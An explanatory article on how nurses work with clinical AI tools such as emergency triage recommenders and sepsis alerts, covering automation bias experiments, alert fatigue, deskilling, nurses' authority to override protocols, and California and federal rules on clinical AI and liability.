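The written reason comes from Shapley values, which measure how much each input raised or lowered this patient's predicted risk relative to the average. The method compares predictions with and without each input, averaging over different combinations of the other inputs. Suppose the average patient has a 20 percent chance of admission and a 52-year-old man with stomach pain has an 8 percent chance. The method might attribute 7 points of the 12-point difference to his normal vital signs, 3 to his age and 2 to his lack of other illnesses. The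 software then puts this into ordinary language.

That explanation could be entirely correct even if the nurse can see that the man is gray, sweating and unable to keep still. The tool has no input for these signs, so its explanation leaves them out. The nurse has to decide whether the signs outweigh a level 4 recommendation and a plausible reason for it.

### What changed at three emergency departments

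Taylor, Chmura and colleagues tested the tool in three emergency departments of the Yale New Haven system and published the results in NEJM AI in 2025. They compared the 180 days before each department introduced the tool with the 180 days after. The departments started at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. Levin and colleagues give the counts for the lower levels, and the first row below was calculated by subtraction.

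| Level the nurse assigned | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4 or 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |

Nurses put almost the same number of patients in the two most urgent levels as before, but far more in the two least urgent. Departments commonly send patients at levels 4 and 5 to a fast-track area, while patients at level 3 tend to wait longest. Correctly moving patients down a level therefore shortens the queue, but a mistake can delay treatment.

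The researchers also found that nurses using the tool were better at identifying patients who went on to need critical care, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article that quotes the study at length. This makes it less likely that nurses simply downgraded everyone. But the study had no comparison department without the tool, so new staff, new routines or a different mix of patients could explain part of the change. The study did not establish whether patients fared better after they left the emergency department.

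Even so, few studies examine nurses working with a triage tool. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, searched for studies published between 2014 and 2024 and included eight. Most used past records, and nurses had little involvement.

### Nurses who agreed often and nurses who agreed seldom

Taylor and colleagues also sorted nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. Nurses with high agreement rates generally did better than the tool alone, and nurses with low rates did worse than it on every measure. Accurate nurses would usually agree with a reasonably accurate tool even if they never looked at it, so these results are not a good reason for managers to press nurses to agree more.

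Suppose triage has only two answers, urgent and not urgent. The tool is right with probability *a*, and the nurse, working independently, is right with probability *p*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*) = (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1)*p*

If a tool is right more than half the time, more accurate nurses will agree with it more often. With a tool that is correct for 80 percent of patients, a nurse who is correct for 90 percent agrees with it 74 percent of the time, and a nurse who is correct for 60 percent agrees 56 percent of the time. Neither nurse has seen the tool's output, so the difference in agreement can't come from the tool helping one nurse more than the other.

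Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the high-agreement nurses may have "possessed greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS" (clinical decision support, the tool). The nurses' patients may also have differed, since a nurse who mostly sees straightforward cases will be right more often and will agree with the tool more often.

In the comparison, the high-agreement nurses were more accurate than the tool. A nurse who accepted every recommendation would only have matched the tool's accuracy, so these nurses must have rejected some of its mistakes.

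A hospital that wants to know whether agreeing with the tool makes nurses more accurate could start by checking how accurate the same nurses were in the 180 days before the tool arrived. If the high-agreement nurses were already more accurate by the same margin, the tool didn't create the gap. A better test would be to show nurses the recommendation for a random half of patients and compare each nurse's accuracy with and without it.

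### What the shift is worth to a hospital

Levin and colleagues estimated the financial effect in the same three departments. After excluding patients who left early, they counted 9.6 percent more visits in the second period, and revenue rose from $138.3 million to $153.7 million. The operating margin rose by $12.6 million if 70 percent of costs stay fixed however many patients come, but by only $0.9 million if every visit costs as much as before.

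The same assumptions determine what a hospital could afford to pay for the tool. A crowded department that became 5 percent more efficient would break even at $66.02 per visit on the first assumption and $4.69 on the second. A department with no unmet demand would break even at $8.00, but only if it could cut overtime and contract labor by 5 percent.

These estimates depend on crediting the tool with the extra visits, which seems generous. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the researchers attribute 15.6 minutes of that drop, or 5 percent of the original stay, to the tool. If each patient takes 5 percent less time, the same staff and space can handle about 5.3 percent more patients, well short of 9.6 percent. The earliest "before" period also started in late 2020, when the pandemic was keeping many people away from hospitals, so part of the growth may have been patients coming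 back.

The evaluation bears on nurses' independence because much of the gain comes from nurses moving patients to levels 4 and 5, which gives the hospital a financial reason to want nurses to accept a less urgent level. The estimate covers only the emergency department's own finances, so it leaves out the later cost of treating a patient whom a nurse wrongly sent to the fast track. Danaher, whose subsidiary Radiometer sells the tool, funded the work. Two of the researchers, Levin and Hinson, work for another Danaher subsidiary and are entitled to royalties.

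### Experiments with wrong advice

Experiments can show how often nurses follow a tool's bad advice, because the researchers know which advice was wrong and can compare answers given with and without it. This is hard to tell from hospital records, because nobody knows what the nurse would have decided alone.

Morey, Rayo and Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, published the most relevant study in 2025. They recruited 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed 10 past intensive care cases on a screen showing vital signs and laboratory results, and rated their concern about the patient. The participants sometimes had no AI help and at other times saw a predicted chance of an emergency, annotations highlighting relevant data, or both.

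*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account of their study, reports that participants did 53 to 67 percent better with AI than without it when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. These percentages describe changes in how well participants' concern separated emergencies from other cases, so a loss can exceed 100 percent. Suppose that without AI, participants rate their concern at 7 on average for emergencies and 4 for other cases, a gap of 3 points. A 60 percent improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points, a 100 percent loss closes it, and a 120 percent loss leaves participants slightly more concerned about the non-emergency cases.

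The misleading predictions worsened nurses' assessments even in cases they found easy without AI. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants couldn't reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away."

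The experiment included only 12 licensed nurses, so it is mainly evidence about students. None of the participants could go and see the patient, which is how a ward nurse would normally check a doubtful score. The experiment therefore shows how a prediction affects someone reading a chart, and the effect at the bedside may be smaller.

Kücking and colleagues tested 223 physicians and nurses on whether the skin around a wound was macerated (softened by moisture). According to Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, correct AI advice multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 10, and wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, wrongly describes the same result as a tenfold increase in probability. If a clinician is right half the time,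 multiplying the odds by 10 raises that to 91 percent, which is less than double.

The clearest accuracy figures come from physicians. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that they rated correctly:

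| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Losses were much smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment in radiography. Participants interpreted each image first, then saw the AI's feedback and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or 9.6 points among students. None of these figures describe nurses. The contrast with the radiologists suggests that committing to an answer first may offer some protection against wrong AI feedback, but the tasks and readers differed too much to prove it.

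The students' results also show how a tool can raise average accuracy while still misleading people. Their accuracy rose 13.0 points with correct feedback and fell 9.6 points with wrong feedback, so their average would improve whenever the AI was right more than 42 percent of the time (9.6/(13.0 + 9.6)). A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would consider such a tool a success and might not notice the patients for whom it turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

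The experiments had mixed results on whether experience protects people from a tool's mistakes. It helped the radiologists, and in Kücking and colleagues' study, people with more work experience were less susceptible to wrong advice. Morey, Rayo and Woods write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from a tool's mistakes, but their sample included few experienced nurses, so it is weak evidence about experience. Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong, so a hospital can't rely on senior staff to catch every error.

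### How accurate a tool would have to be

People seem to adjust little to a tool's accuracy. Tajima reanalyzed data from an experiment in which laypeople used a model to predict whether speed daters would want to meet again. Participants' final answers matched the model's 64 percent of the time when the model was 50 percent accurate, and 66 percent of the time when it was 80 percent accurate.

Tajima uses such data to simulate nurses' errors. In the more complete version of the model, the nurse follows the tool in a share *R* of cases. The tool is right with probability *A*, and the nurse, when not following it, is right with probability *p*:

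error rate = *R*(1 − *A*) + (1 − *R*)(1 − *p*)

A nurse who is right 85 percent of the time when working alone has an error rate of 15 percent. If the nurse uses a tool that is right only 70 percent of the time and follows its advice in two-thirds of cases, the error rate rises to 25 percent. This calculation assumes that the nurse is as likely to follow wrong advice as right advice. A nurse who can sometimes tell wrong advice from right would do better.

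Tajima estimates that a tool would have to be right about 89 percent of the time to keep errors by novice nurses in complex cases below 10 percent. That figure comes from a simpler version of the model, in which nurses make no mistakes of their own. Tajima also assumed the effects of experience and complexity instead of measuring them, and presents the thresholds as illustrations, so the 89 percent figure is not suitable as a purchasing standard for hospitals.

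### Alert fatigue and how to measure it

The share of alerts that nurses dismiss is the easiest measure of alert fatigue, but it is misleading by itself. If 85 of 100 alerts are false, a nurse who examines every patient and dismisses the false ones is doing the job well. Nurses have alert fatigue when they stop responding to the correct alerts too.

Suppose a hospital's tool produces 200 alerts in March, 30 of them correct. Nurses examine 150 of the patients, including 27 of the 30. The hospital then lowers the tool's alert threshold to catch more cases. In June, the tool produces 400 alerts, 40 of them correct, but nurses examine only 200 patients, including 24 of the 40. The tool identifies 10 more patients in danger than it did in March, but nurses examine three fewer such patients. The hospital would see this only if it followed up the alerts nurses dismissed as well as the ones they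 accepted.

Busy shifts make alert fatigue harder to measure because they bring more alerts and leave less time to answer them. To separate fatigue from workload, a hospital could reduce repeat alerts on some wards but not on similar ones, then compare how quickly nurses respond to the correct alerts. Response times also help identify replies made without an assessment. A reply one second after the alert opens can't reflect an examination unless the nurse had just done one. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a review with recommendations for managers, advises hospitals to monitor overrides and signs of alert fatigue after installing a tool.

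A single mistake can also put people off a tool. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* describes this as algorithmic aversion. It cites experiments in which people who had seen a model make an error trusted it less, even though it outperformed humans. If nurses are ignoring a tool, the hospital should find out whether the cause is too many alerts or a memorable error, because reducing alerts won't restore trust lost after an error.

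One memorable success can have the opposite effect. UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts uses a triage tool called KATE. In TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage*, Ken Shanahan, a nurse who directs emergency medicine there, recalled that a nurse had disagreed with the tool about how ill a patient was. About 20 minutes later, the patient had a seizure. The nurses were "definitely sold at that point," he said. The tool may well have been right, but one case is weak evidence of how often it is right when a nurse disagrees with it. Nurses who remember the seizure may still be slower to question its next recommendation.

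### Whether nurses lose skill

Nurses who seldom assess patients without an AI tool may get worse at it, and then be less able to notice when the tool is wrong. New nurses might never develop the skill. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses*, describe emergency nurses' work as moving from collecting data and judging by experience to supervising and checking AI recommendations. They interviewed 22 nurses in Shanghai who had used such systems for six months to three years. The study recorded how the nurses saw this change but did not test what they could do without the tools.

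*Artificial intelligence literacy in nursing* argues that over-reliance can undermine professional judgment, citing a study in which caregivers tended to follow a tool's recommendations without interpreting them. That is evidence of automation bias, which could disappear as soon as the tool is switched off, whereas a loss of skill would remain.

*Contributions of Artificial Intelligence to Decision Making in Nursing*, a review, suggests that clear explanations of a tool's output may also help novice nurses learn to reason through a case. Shanahan said that triage accuracy at UMass Memorial rose from around 55 percent to between 65 and 70 percent after KATE was introduced. These are the hospital's own figures, and other improvement projects ran at the same time. The rise could mean that nurses learned from the tool or that they copied its output.

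Testing nurses without the tool would distinguish these explanations. A hospital could have nurses triage written cases unaided before the tool arrives, then triage different cases of similar difficulty six months and a year later. It would need a comparison group in a department without the tool. Nurses normally improve with experience, so a flat score could hide a loss. The results would matter most for computer outages, when nurses have to triage without a recommendation.

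Reliance can also degrade later versions of a tool. I.M. Matters (2023) describes simulations in which hospitals used a model's predictions in patient care and then retrained it on the resulting records. After one round of retraining, the model lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity. If staff treat a patient because of a prediction and the patient recovers, the record shows a high-risk patient who did well. A new model trained on records like this may learn that such patients are safe. The researchers recommend recording how and when predictions influence decisions.

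### Three remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for automation bias is to have nurses record their own view before they see the score. The nurse enters a triage level, sees the recommendation, and then keeps or changes the entry. The main drawback is the added time, since nurses have three to five minutes to assess and classify a patient, according to Mao and colleagues. The three Yale New Haven departments each saw about 165 patients a day after the tool was introduced, so an extra 10 seconds per patient would add about 28 minutes a day in each department. The step is feasible on a large scale, since nurses in the Mount Sinai study recorded their own predictions for 46,912 visits.

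This approach can fail if a nurse in a hurry enters level 3 for everyone and waits for the recommendation, or if a nurse who has committed to an answer is too reluctant to change it. It is also harder to apply on wards, where a score can refresh every 15 minutes and is often visible in the patient list. A ward could instead ask nurses for a worry score at the start of each shift, before they open the list.

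Showing the inputs behind a score gives nurses more to read, and the evidence that it reduces automation bias is weak. Explanations made little difference at Ohio State when a prediction was also on the screen. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, which draws on a survey, still recommends explanations to help nurses spot mismatches between the patient and the output. Explanations are likely to work best when the mistake is in the data. For example, the screen could show that the model assumed a patient on oxygen was breathing room air because nobody had charted the oxygen. A screen that lists each reading with its time and marks missing entries would therefore be more useful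 than a fluent written justification of the result.

A hospital could also show the relevant data without a predicted risk. In the Ohio State experiment, annotations alone had an effect similar to that of predictions, but weaker. Leaving out the prediction would therefore reduce both the harm from wrong predictions and the benefit of right ones.

Sending fewer alerts is the obvious way to reduce fatigue, but it means missing some patients. The hospital in the June example would do better to return to its March threshold, because its nurses reached more patients in danger then, with half as many alerts. A hospital whose nurses still examine nearly everyone flagged would miss patients in danger if it raised its threshold. Silencing repeat alerts for the same patient usually misses fewer patients than raising the threshold, provided that a clear worsening triggers a new alert. With fewer alerts,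 though, nurses may take the absence of one as reassurance, which is a form of automation bias.

Training can warn nurses that the tool makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which such warnings made people less likely to adopt a biased AI's errors. The task, tissue samples and diseases were fictitious, so the result may not apply to nurses on a busy shift. Warnings are easy to add, but nurses may stop noticing a standard message on every screen, as they do with alerts. Examples of the tool's mistakes at their own hospital, including what the nurse could have seen at the time, would probably be more useful.

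## Who has the authority to override the tool

A nurse with good reason to think a tool is wrong may still lack the authority to act. Most nurses can dismiss an alert on the screen. But if the alert has already triggered a treatment protocol, normally only a physician or another prescriber can change the treatment, and a nurse who refuses to follow the protocol may be disciplined.

### How an estimate becomes an order

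A sepsis model only estimates risk. Four steps can turn its estimate into treatment:

1. The hospital sets an alert threshold. Suppose one in five patients whose score reaches it has sepsis.
2. A protocol lists what staff should do after an alert, such as drawing blood and starting fluids. Physicians approve it in advance as a standing order, so nurses don't have to wait for a separate order for each patient.
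3. The charge nurse sees the alert and tells the bedside nurse to start the protocol.
4. The bedside nurse carries it out.

The charge nurse gives the same instruction for a patient with a 20 percent chance of sepsis as for one who certainly has it. The people who chose the tool's threshold and wrote the protocol had a typical patient in mind. The bedside nurse has the least authority to change the protocol, but is often the first person to compare it with the particular patient.

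Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, allows standing orders only if the hospital's medical staff and its nursing and pharmacy leaders approve them, they fit recognized guidelines, and the hospital reviews them regularly. A prescriber must also sign for the treatment in the patient's record. Legally, then, the fluids that follow an alert are given on a prescriber's order, even if no prescriber has seen the patient yet.

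### The dialysis patient in Henderson

Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient, has worked at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson for 14 years. He was helping in the emergency department and still listening to the ambulance crew's report when the sepsis alert appeared. When he warned that the fluids could harm the patient, the charge nurse told him to give them anyway because of the alert. The dispute ended only because a physician overheard it and ordered dopamine instead.

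This is the account Hart gave Scientific American. A hospital spokesperson declined to discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes, the expertise and judgment of our care teams." The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms and near misses, also lists the case, but the entry's only source is the Scientific American article, so it doesn't corroborate his account.

The charge nurse may have had a better case than it appears in the story. A dialysis patient in septic shock may still need fluids, usually in small amounts with an examination after each. Dopamine has risks too, including an irregular heartbeat. Hart's objection was still a good reason to ask a physician before giving a standard volume.

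Hart could refuse to give the fluids, but he couldn't order anything in their place. If no physician had been within earshot, his refusal would have left a woman with dangerously low blood pressure untreated until someone reached a physician. A nurse's right to refuse therefore protects a patient only if a prescriber can respond within minutes.

### The leukemia patient in Sacramento

Melissa Beebe, the UC Davis nurse who found the BioButton's alerts unhelpful, had earlier disputed an alert indicating that one of her cancer patients had sepsis. She was sure it was wrong because she thought the algorithm had failed to account for his leukemia. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarizes the Wall Street Journal report in which she described the dispute.

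Beebe said hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol once a patient had been flagged. She would have needed a physician's approval to override the alert, and she could have faced discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood, although doing so could expose the patient to infection and add to his costs. The test came back negative for sepsis. Beebe said she felt "moral distress" at knowing the right thing to do and being unable to do it.

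UC Davis disagreed with her about the rules. It said protocols such as drawing blood after a sepsis alert were recommended but not required, and that nurses were not disciplined for overriding an algorithm unless their decision was "blatantly against standards of care." It said a nurse who felt strongly that a protocol didn't make sense for a patient should use clinical judgment and contact the physician.

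Both versions end with a call to a physician, but they differ on whether the nurse needs the physician's permission or only has to inform the physician, and on what happens if the nurse is wrong. The written protocol could settle the first point, but not the second. A nurse who expects to be disciplined for a mistake will treat the protocol as mandatory, whatever the hospital's policy is.

The negative result doesn't prove that Beebe should have been free to skip the test. Infection can be hard to recognize in a cancer patient, even for a confident nurse. Drawing blood also carries much less risk than giving several liters of fluid to someone whose kidneys have failed. A hospital could reasonably require a physician's agreement before a nurse skips a low-risk test, while letting any nurse pause a treatment that might cause serious harm.

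### Why hospitals want fast, uniform treatment

Since October 2015, Medicare has measured how hospitals treat sepsis. Its measure, SEP-1, is based on a bundle, a set of steps that staff must complete by fixed deadlines. For severe sepsis, they must measure lactate, draw blood cultures and start broad-spectrum antibiotics within three hours, and repeat the lactate test within six hours if the first result was high. Patients with very low blood pressure or a very high lactate level must also get 30 milliliters of fluid per kilogram of body weight, followed by vasopressors if their blood pressure stays low.

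A hospital gets credit for a patient only if staff complete every step that applies. Suppose five steps apply and staff complete each one on time for 95 percent of patients. If delays in one step are unrelated to delays in the others, only about 77 percent of patients get all five on time (0.95⁵). To reach 90 percent, staff would have to complete each step on time for about 98 percent of patients. The easiest way to do that is to start every step automatically and leave little to individual judgment.

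Medicare publishes the results, and since fiscal year 2026 they have also counted toward a program that raises or lowers hospitals' payments.

Medicare doesn't require hospitals to treat every patient who triggers a sepsis alert. Medicare's sepsis measure times treatment from when the record shows a suspected infection, signs of inflammation and organ damage within a few hours of each other, or from when a clinician documents severe sepsis. It includes only patients whose final diagnoses include sepsis, so giving a patient antibiotics and two liters of fluid after a false alert doesn't affect the hospital's score. But the score falls if a patient with sepsis gets antibiotics 20 minutes late. Hospitals therefore have a reason to start treatment at the alert, even though most sepsis alerts are false.

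A prescriber can now order a smaller volume of fluid for a patient like Hart's without failing the measure, as long as the prescriber records a reason, such as kidney or heart failure. But a bedside nurse can't record this exception, so it only helps if the nurse reaches a prescriber in time.

There is a good case for sepsis protocols despite these incentives. New York State began requiring hospitals to have them in 2013, after an emergency department sent home 12-year-old Rory Staunton, who later died of sepsis. In a 2017 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Seymour and colleagues analyzed 49,331 patients treated under the New York rules. Each additional hour taken to complete the three-hour bundle was associated with 4 percent higher odds of death in the hospital, as was each additional hour taken to give antibiotics. They found no clear association between the time taken to complete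 the fluids and the odds of death. The study was observational, but it supports hurrying antibiotics more than the fluids that Hart refused to give.

Protocols also protect patients from individual error. A patient who sees a tired or newly qualified nurse at 4 a.m. should get the same blood tests as one who sees an expert at noon. Patients would lose much of that protection if every nurse could ignore the protocol without giving a reason. A protocol can also give a nurse more authority, because a standing order lets the nurse draw blood cultures before a physician calls back.

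A protocol written for typical patients will be wrong for some atypical ones. A protocol that requires nurses to check for dialysis and heart failure before giving fluids keeps most of the speed and avoids the most predictable harm.

### What a nurse can usually do under hospital policy

"Override" can mean several things, and a nurse may have the authority to do some of them but not others. The table shows how this authority is usually divided in US hospitals, though state law and hospital policy vary.

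| Action | Who can usually take it |
|---|---|
| Dismiss the alert on the screen | Bedside nurse |
| Examine the patient and repeat vital signs | Bedside nurse |
| Withhold a treatment that seems unsafe | Bedside nurse, who must promptly tell the prescriber |
| Assign the patient to another nurse | Charge nurse |
| Cancel the order or choose another treatment | Physician or other prescriber |
| Change the alert threshold or the protocol | Hospital committee |

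In Henderson, Hart and the charge nurse disagreed about the third action, and the physician settled the disagreement by taking the fifth action. The charge nurse had the authority to assign staff and run the shift, but that authority did not make an unsafe treatment safe or relieve Hart of responsibility for giving it.

Hospitals seem to differ widely in how much authority they give nurses to override AI tools. Becker's Hospital Review cites a National Nurses United survey of 1,042 nurses, about 250 of whom said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of those, 17 percent could override the algorithm, 34 percent needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 31 percent weren't allowed to override it.

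Some hospitals use a tool's output only to prompt an assessment. When Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston introduced CONCERN, which estimates risk partly from nurses' charting, nurses hesitated to use it, and leaders assured them that it was meant to support their judgment. According to Patricia Dykes, a research director there, a raised score prompts nurses to work out what is happening with the patient. The score doesn't automatically trigger treatment, so nurses who disagree with it don't have to refuse an order.

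### What professional standards add

Professional standards make nurses responsible for their decisions but can't guarantee them the authority to carry those decisions out. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the International Council of Nurses' code, which holds nurses personally accountable for ethical practice and expects them to use judgment when they accept a task. California's nursing regulations go further and require a registered nurse to act as the patient's advocate, which includes taking action to change decisions that go against the patient's interests.

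The American Nurses Association, the largest US professional body for nurses, convened a panel on AI in April 2026 and published its conclusions in May. The announcement (American Nurses Association, 2026) lists unclear accountability and liability among the main risks, along with the erosion of judgment through overreliance on AI. The panel called for nurses to lead the writing of guardrails, and for a practical guide to AI and better training.

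*ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the panel wants nurses to have final authority over all care decisions. Taken literally, this would give most nurses more authority than the law allows, since a registered nurse generally can't prescribe dopamine. The American Nurses Association's *Artificial intelligence is changing nursing. Nurses must shape what comes next* more modestly calls nurses "the accountable decision-makers for patient care." The report also treats tools whose reasoning nurses can't understand as incompatible with professional accountability, a standard that many machine-learned scores now in use would fail.

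Hospitals don't have to follow the panel's report. The association neither licenses nurses nor employs them on wards, so a nurse can use the report to argue a case but can't rely on it to protect their job. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI have also issued guidance. Slides from Florida State University describe that guidance as voluntary too, but likely to shape accreditation.

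El Arab and colleagues point out that a rule keeping a nurse in charge is not enough on its own, because a nurse at the end of a process may have too little time or information to review the output properly, or no way to stop what follows. The nurse is then accountable for a decision that somebody else has effectively made.

### What union contracts can enforce

A union contract can give nurses rights that professional standards can't, because the union can challenge a breach through a grievance and then arbitration. In 2026, several New York hospitals agreed to three-year contracts with AI safeguards after a 41-day strike by members of the New York State Nurses Association.

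The first prominent dispute over those safeguards concerned jobs rather than overrides. Thubron reports in *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* that Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 nurses who reviewed records to show insurers that care was medically necessary. The union said that Datavant software was replacing them and that this violated the new contract. Montefiore called the union's claims inaccurate and misleading, and described the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork.

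Thubron doesn't quote the contract's AI terms, so readers can't tell from the article who is right or whether a nurse at one of these hospitals may override a sepsis alert. Montefiore's reply shows how much may depend on definitions. If a safeguard covers only clinical AI, the hospital and the union can disagree about whether a program is clinical before they discuss what it does. A contract also covers only the hospitals and staff that are party to it, so it wouldn't help a nonunion nurse elsewhere.

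### California's two bills on overriding AI

The California Nurses Association, an affiliate of National Nurses United, sponsored two AI bills in 2026. AB 1979 dealt with clinicians' independence in general, and AB 2575 with the consequences for those who override a tool. The legislature passed both. In *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, National Nurses United urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign them. On September 30, he signed AB 1979 and vetoed AB 2575.

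California's AB 1979 takes effect on January 1, 2027. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains that the law requires hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices to take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed professional's independent judgment when a clinical decision support system informs care. The law defines such a system as AI whose output aids decisions about the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment. This definition covers AI sepsis alerts and triage tools, but it may not cover NEWS2, which uses a fixed formula, or an acuity score used only for staffing.

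The law also bars AI from independently performing clinical functions that require a license, and from directing unlicensed staff to perform them. Violations count as unprofessional conduct, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). The Medical Board of California and other professional boards enforce the law.

Nobody yet knows how much AB 1979 will change in hospitals. Physicians had opposed earlier versions that would have banned AI more broadly, according to the Chinese-language World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*. After the bill's author narrowed it, the state's hospital and medical associations became neutral. Spokespeople for the author and the nurses' union gave no example of a current use that the law would prohibit.

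It is unclear whether a hospital preserves nurses' independent judgment in a situation like Beebe's. The hospital could argue that it does, because any nurse may call a physician about a doubtful alert. A nurse could reply that judgment isn't independent if being wrong leads to discipline. The phrase "reasonable steps" doesn't settle the question, and courts and boards have yet to interpret it.

AB 2575 would have prohibited employers from retaliating against workers who used their professional judgment in caring for patients, and let those workers complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, according to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026). An earlier version of the bill, which LegiScan's *Bill Text* reproduces, also required hospitals to notify users in writing that they were authorized to override the tool.

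Hospitals, physicians and health plans opposed the bill. Their coalition argued in the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) that under the bill, workers could ignore potentially lifesaving information without review. It also claimed that a hospital could face liability for correcting a clinician's error through peer review or discipline. The bill's author, Liz Ortega, told Capitol Weekly that nurses would still have to follow the standard of care.

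The coalition raised a valid concern about discipline. If a nurse dismisses an alert without examining a patient who then dies of sepsis, the hospital must be able to respond to the missing examination. It can do so without punishing the override itself, by judging whether the nurse examined the patient, recorded the findings and told a prescriber when necessary. However, the hospital's motive is hard to prove, because an employer that wants to discourage overrides could describe the discipline as a response to poor care.

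Holland & Knight report that Newsom vetoed the bill because he considered its "solely based on" standard of proof impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. He supported the bill's aims and urged the legislature to return to the subject. Azra Bihorac, in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), notes that his veto message did not discuss the bill's separate provision on liability.

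Starting July 1, 2027, another California law, SB 947, will prohibit employers from disciplining or firing someone on the basis of software output alone. If a hospital's software flags a nurse for dismissing too many alerts, a manager will need other evidence before disciplining the nurse. The law doesn't stop a manager from disciplining a nurse for an override that the manager has personally reviewed. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for, but the two that failed were both meant to protect health care workers.

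### Federal rules and other states

Federal rules on decision support mostly concern the product and the information that comes with it. A 2016 law exempts some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it lets them independently review the basis for a recommendation so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Since January 2025, developers of certified health record systems have had to give users access to information about their predictive tools, including how they tested those tools. In December 2025, the government proposed dropping much of that requirement.

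A separate rule under the Affordable Care Act requires hospitals that receive federal health funds to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination caused by decision support tools. None of these rules gives a nurse the right to override a tool or protects a nurse who does.

Other states have adopted laws resembling AB 1979. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026) reports that some of these laws say providers keep independent judgment when they use AI. Several states also prohibit health plans from using AI to make clinical decisions without a clinician's involvement, and similar bills are pending in Congress. Those measures concern insurers' decisions, so they wouldn't help a nurse who disagrees with a hospital's protocol.

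State laws may face federal opposition. A December 2025 executive order favors a national policy that burdens AI as little as possible and directs the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI rules, according to National Nurses United's *A.I.'s impact on nursing and health care*. The order doesn't repeal state laws by itself, so AB 1979 will apply in January unless a court or Congress blocks it.

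| Measure | Status | Effect on overriding |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare's SEP-1 measure | In force | Lets a prescriber, but not a bedside nurse, document a reason for less fluid |
| Federal decision support rules | In force, with one partial repeal proposed | Cover product design, information and discrimination, but give no right to override |
| New York nurses' contracts | Agreed in 2026 for three years | Include AI safeguards that the union can enforce |
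| American Nurses Association report | Published May 2026, not binding | Supports nurses as accountable decision-makers |
| California AB 1979 | Signed, takes effect January 1, 2027 | Requires reasonable steps to preserve independent judgment |
| California SB 947 | Signed, takes effect July 1, 2027 | Bars discipline based on software output alone |
| California AB 2575 | Vetoed September 30, 2026 | Would have barred retaliation and limited one liability defense |

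### Liability for following a wrong alert

A patient who sues for negligence must generally show that a clinician failed to act as a reasonably careful colleague would have, and that this failure caused harm. The same test applies whether the nurse followed the tool or overrode it.

If Hart had given the fluids and the woman had ended up on a ventilator, the protocol and the charge nurse's instruction would have helped his defense. They might not have been a complete defense, because he had seen the catheter and recognized the danger. A nurse who notices a risk and proceeds anyway can be in a worse legal position than one who had no way of knowing about it.

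The hospital would probably also be liable, because employers are generally responsible for their employees' negligence at work. The patient could also argue that the hospital was careless to use a protocol with no exception for dialysis. She might also sue the company that made the tool. According to CalMatters, California law bars anyone who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously.

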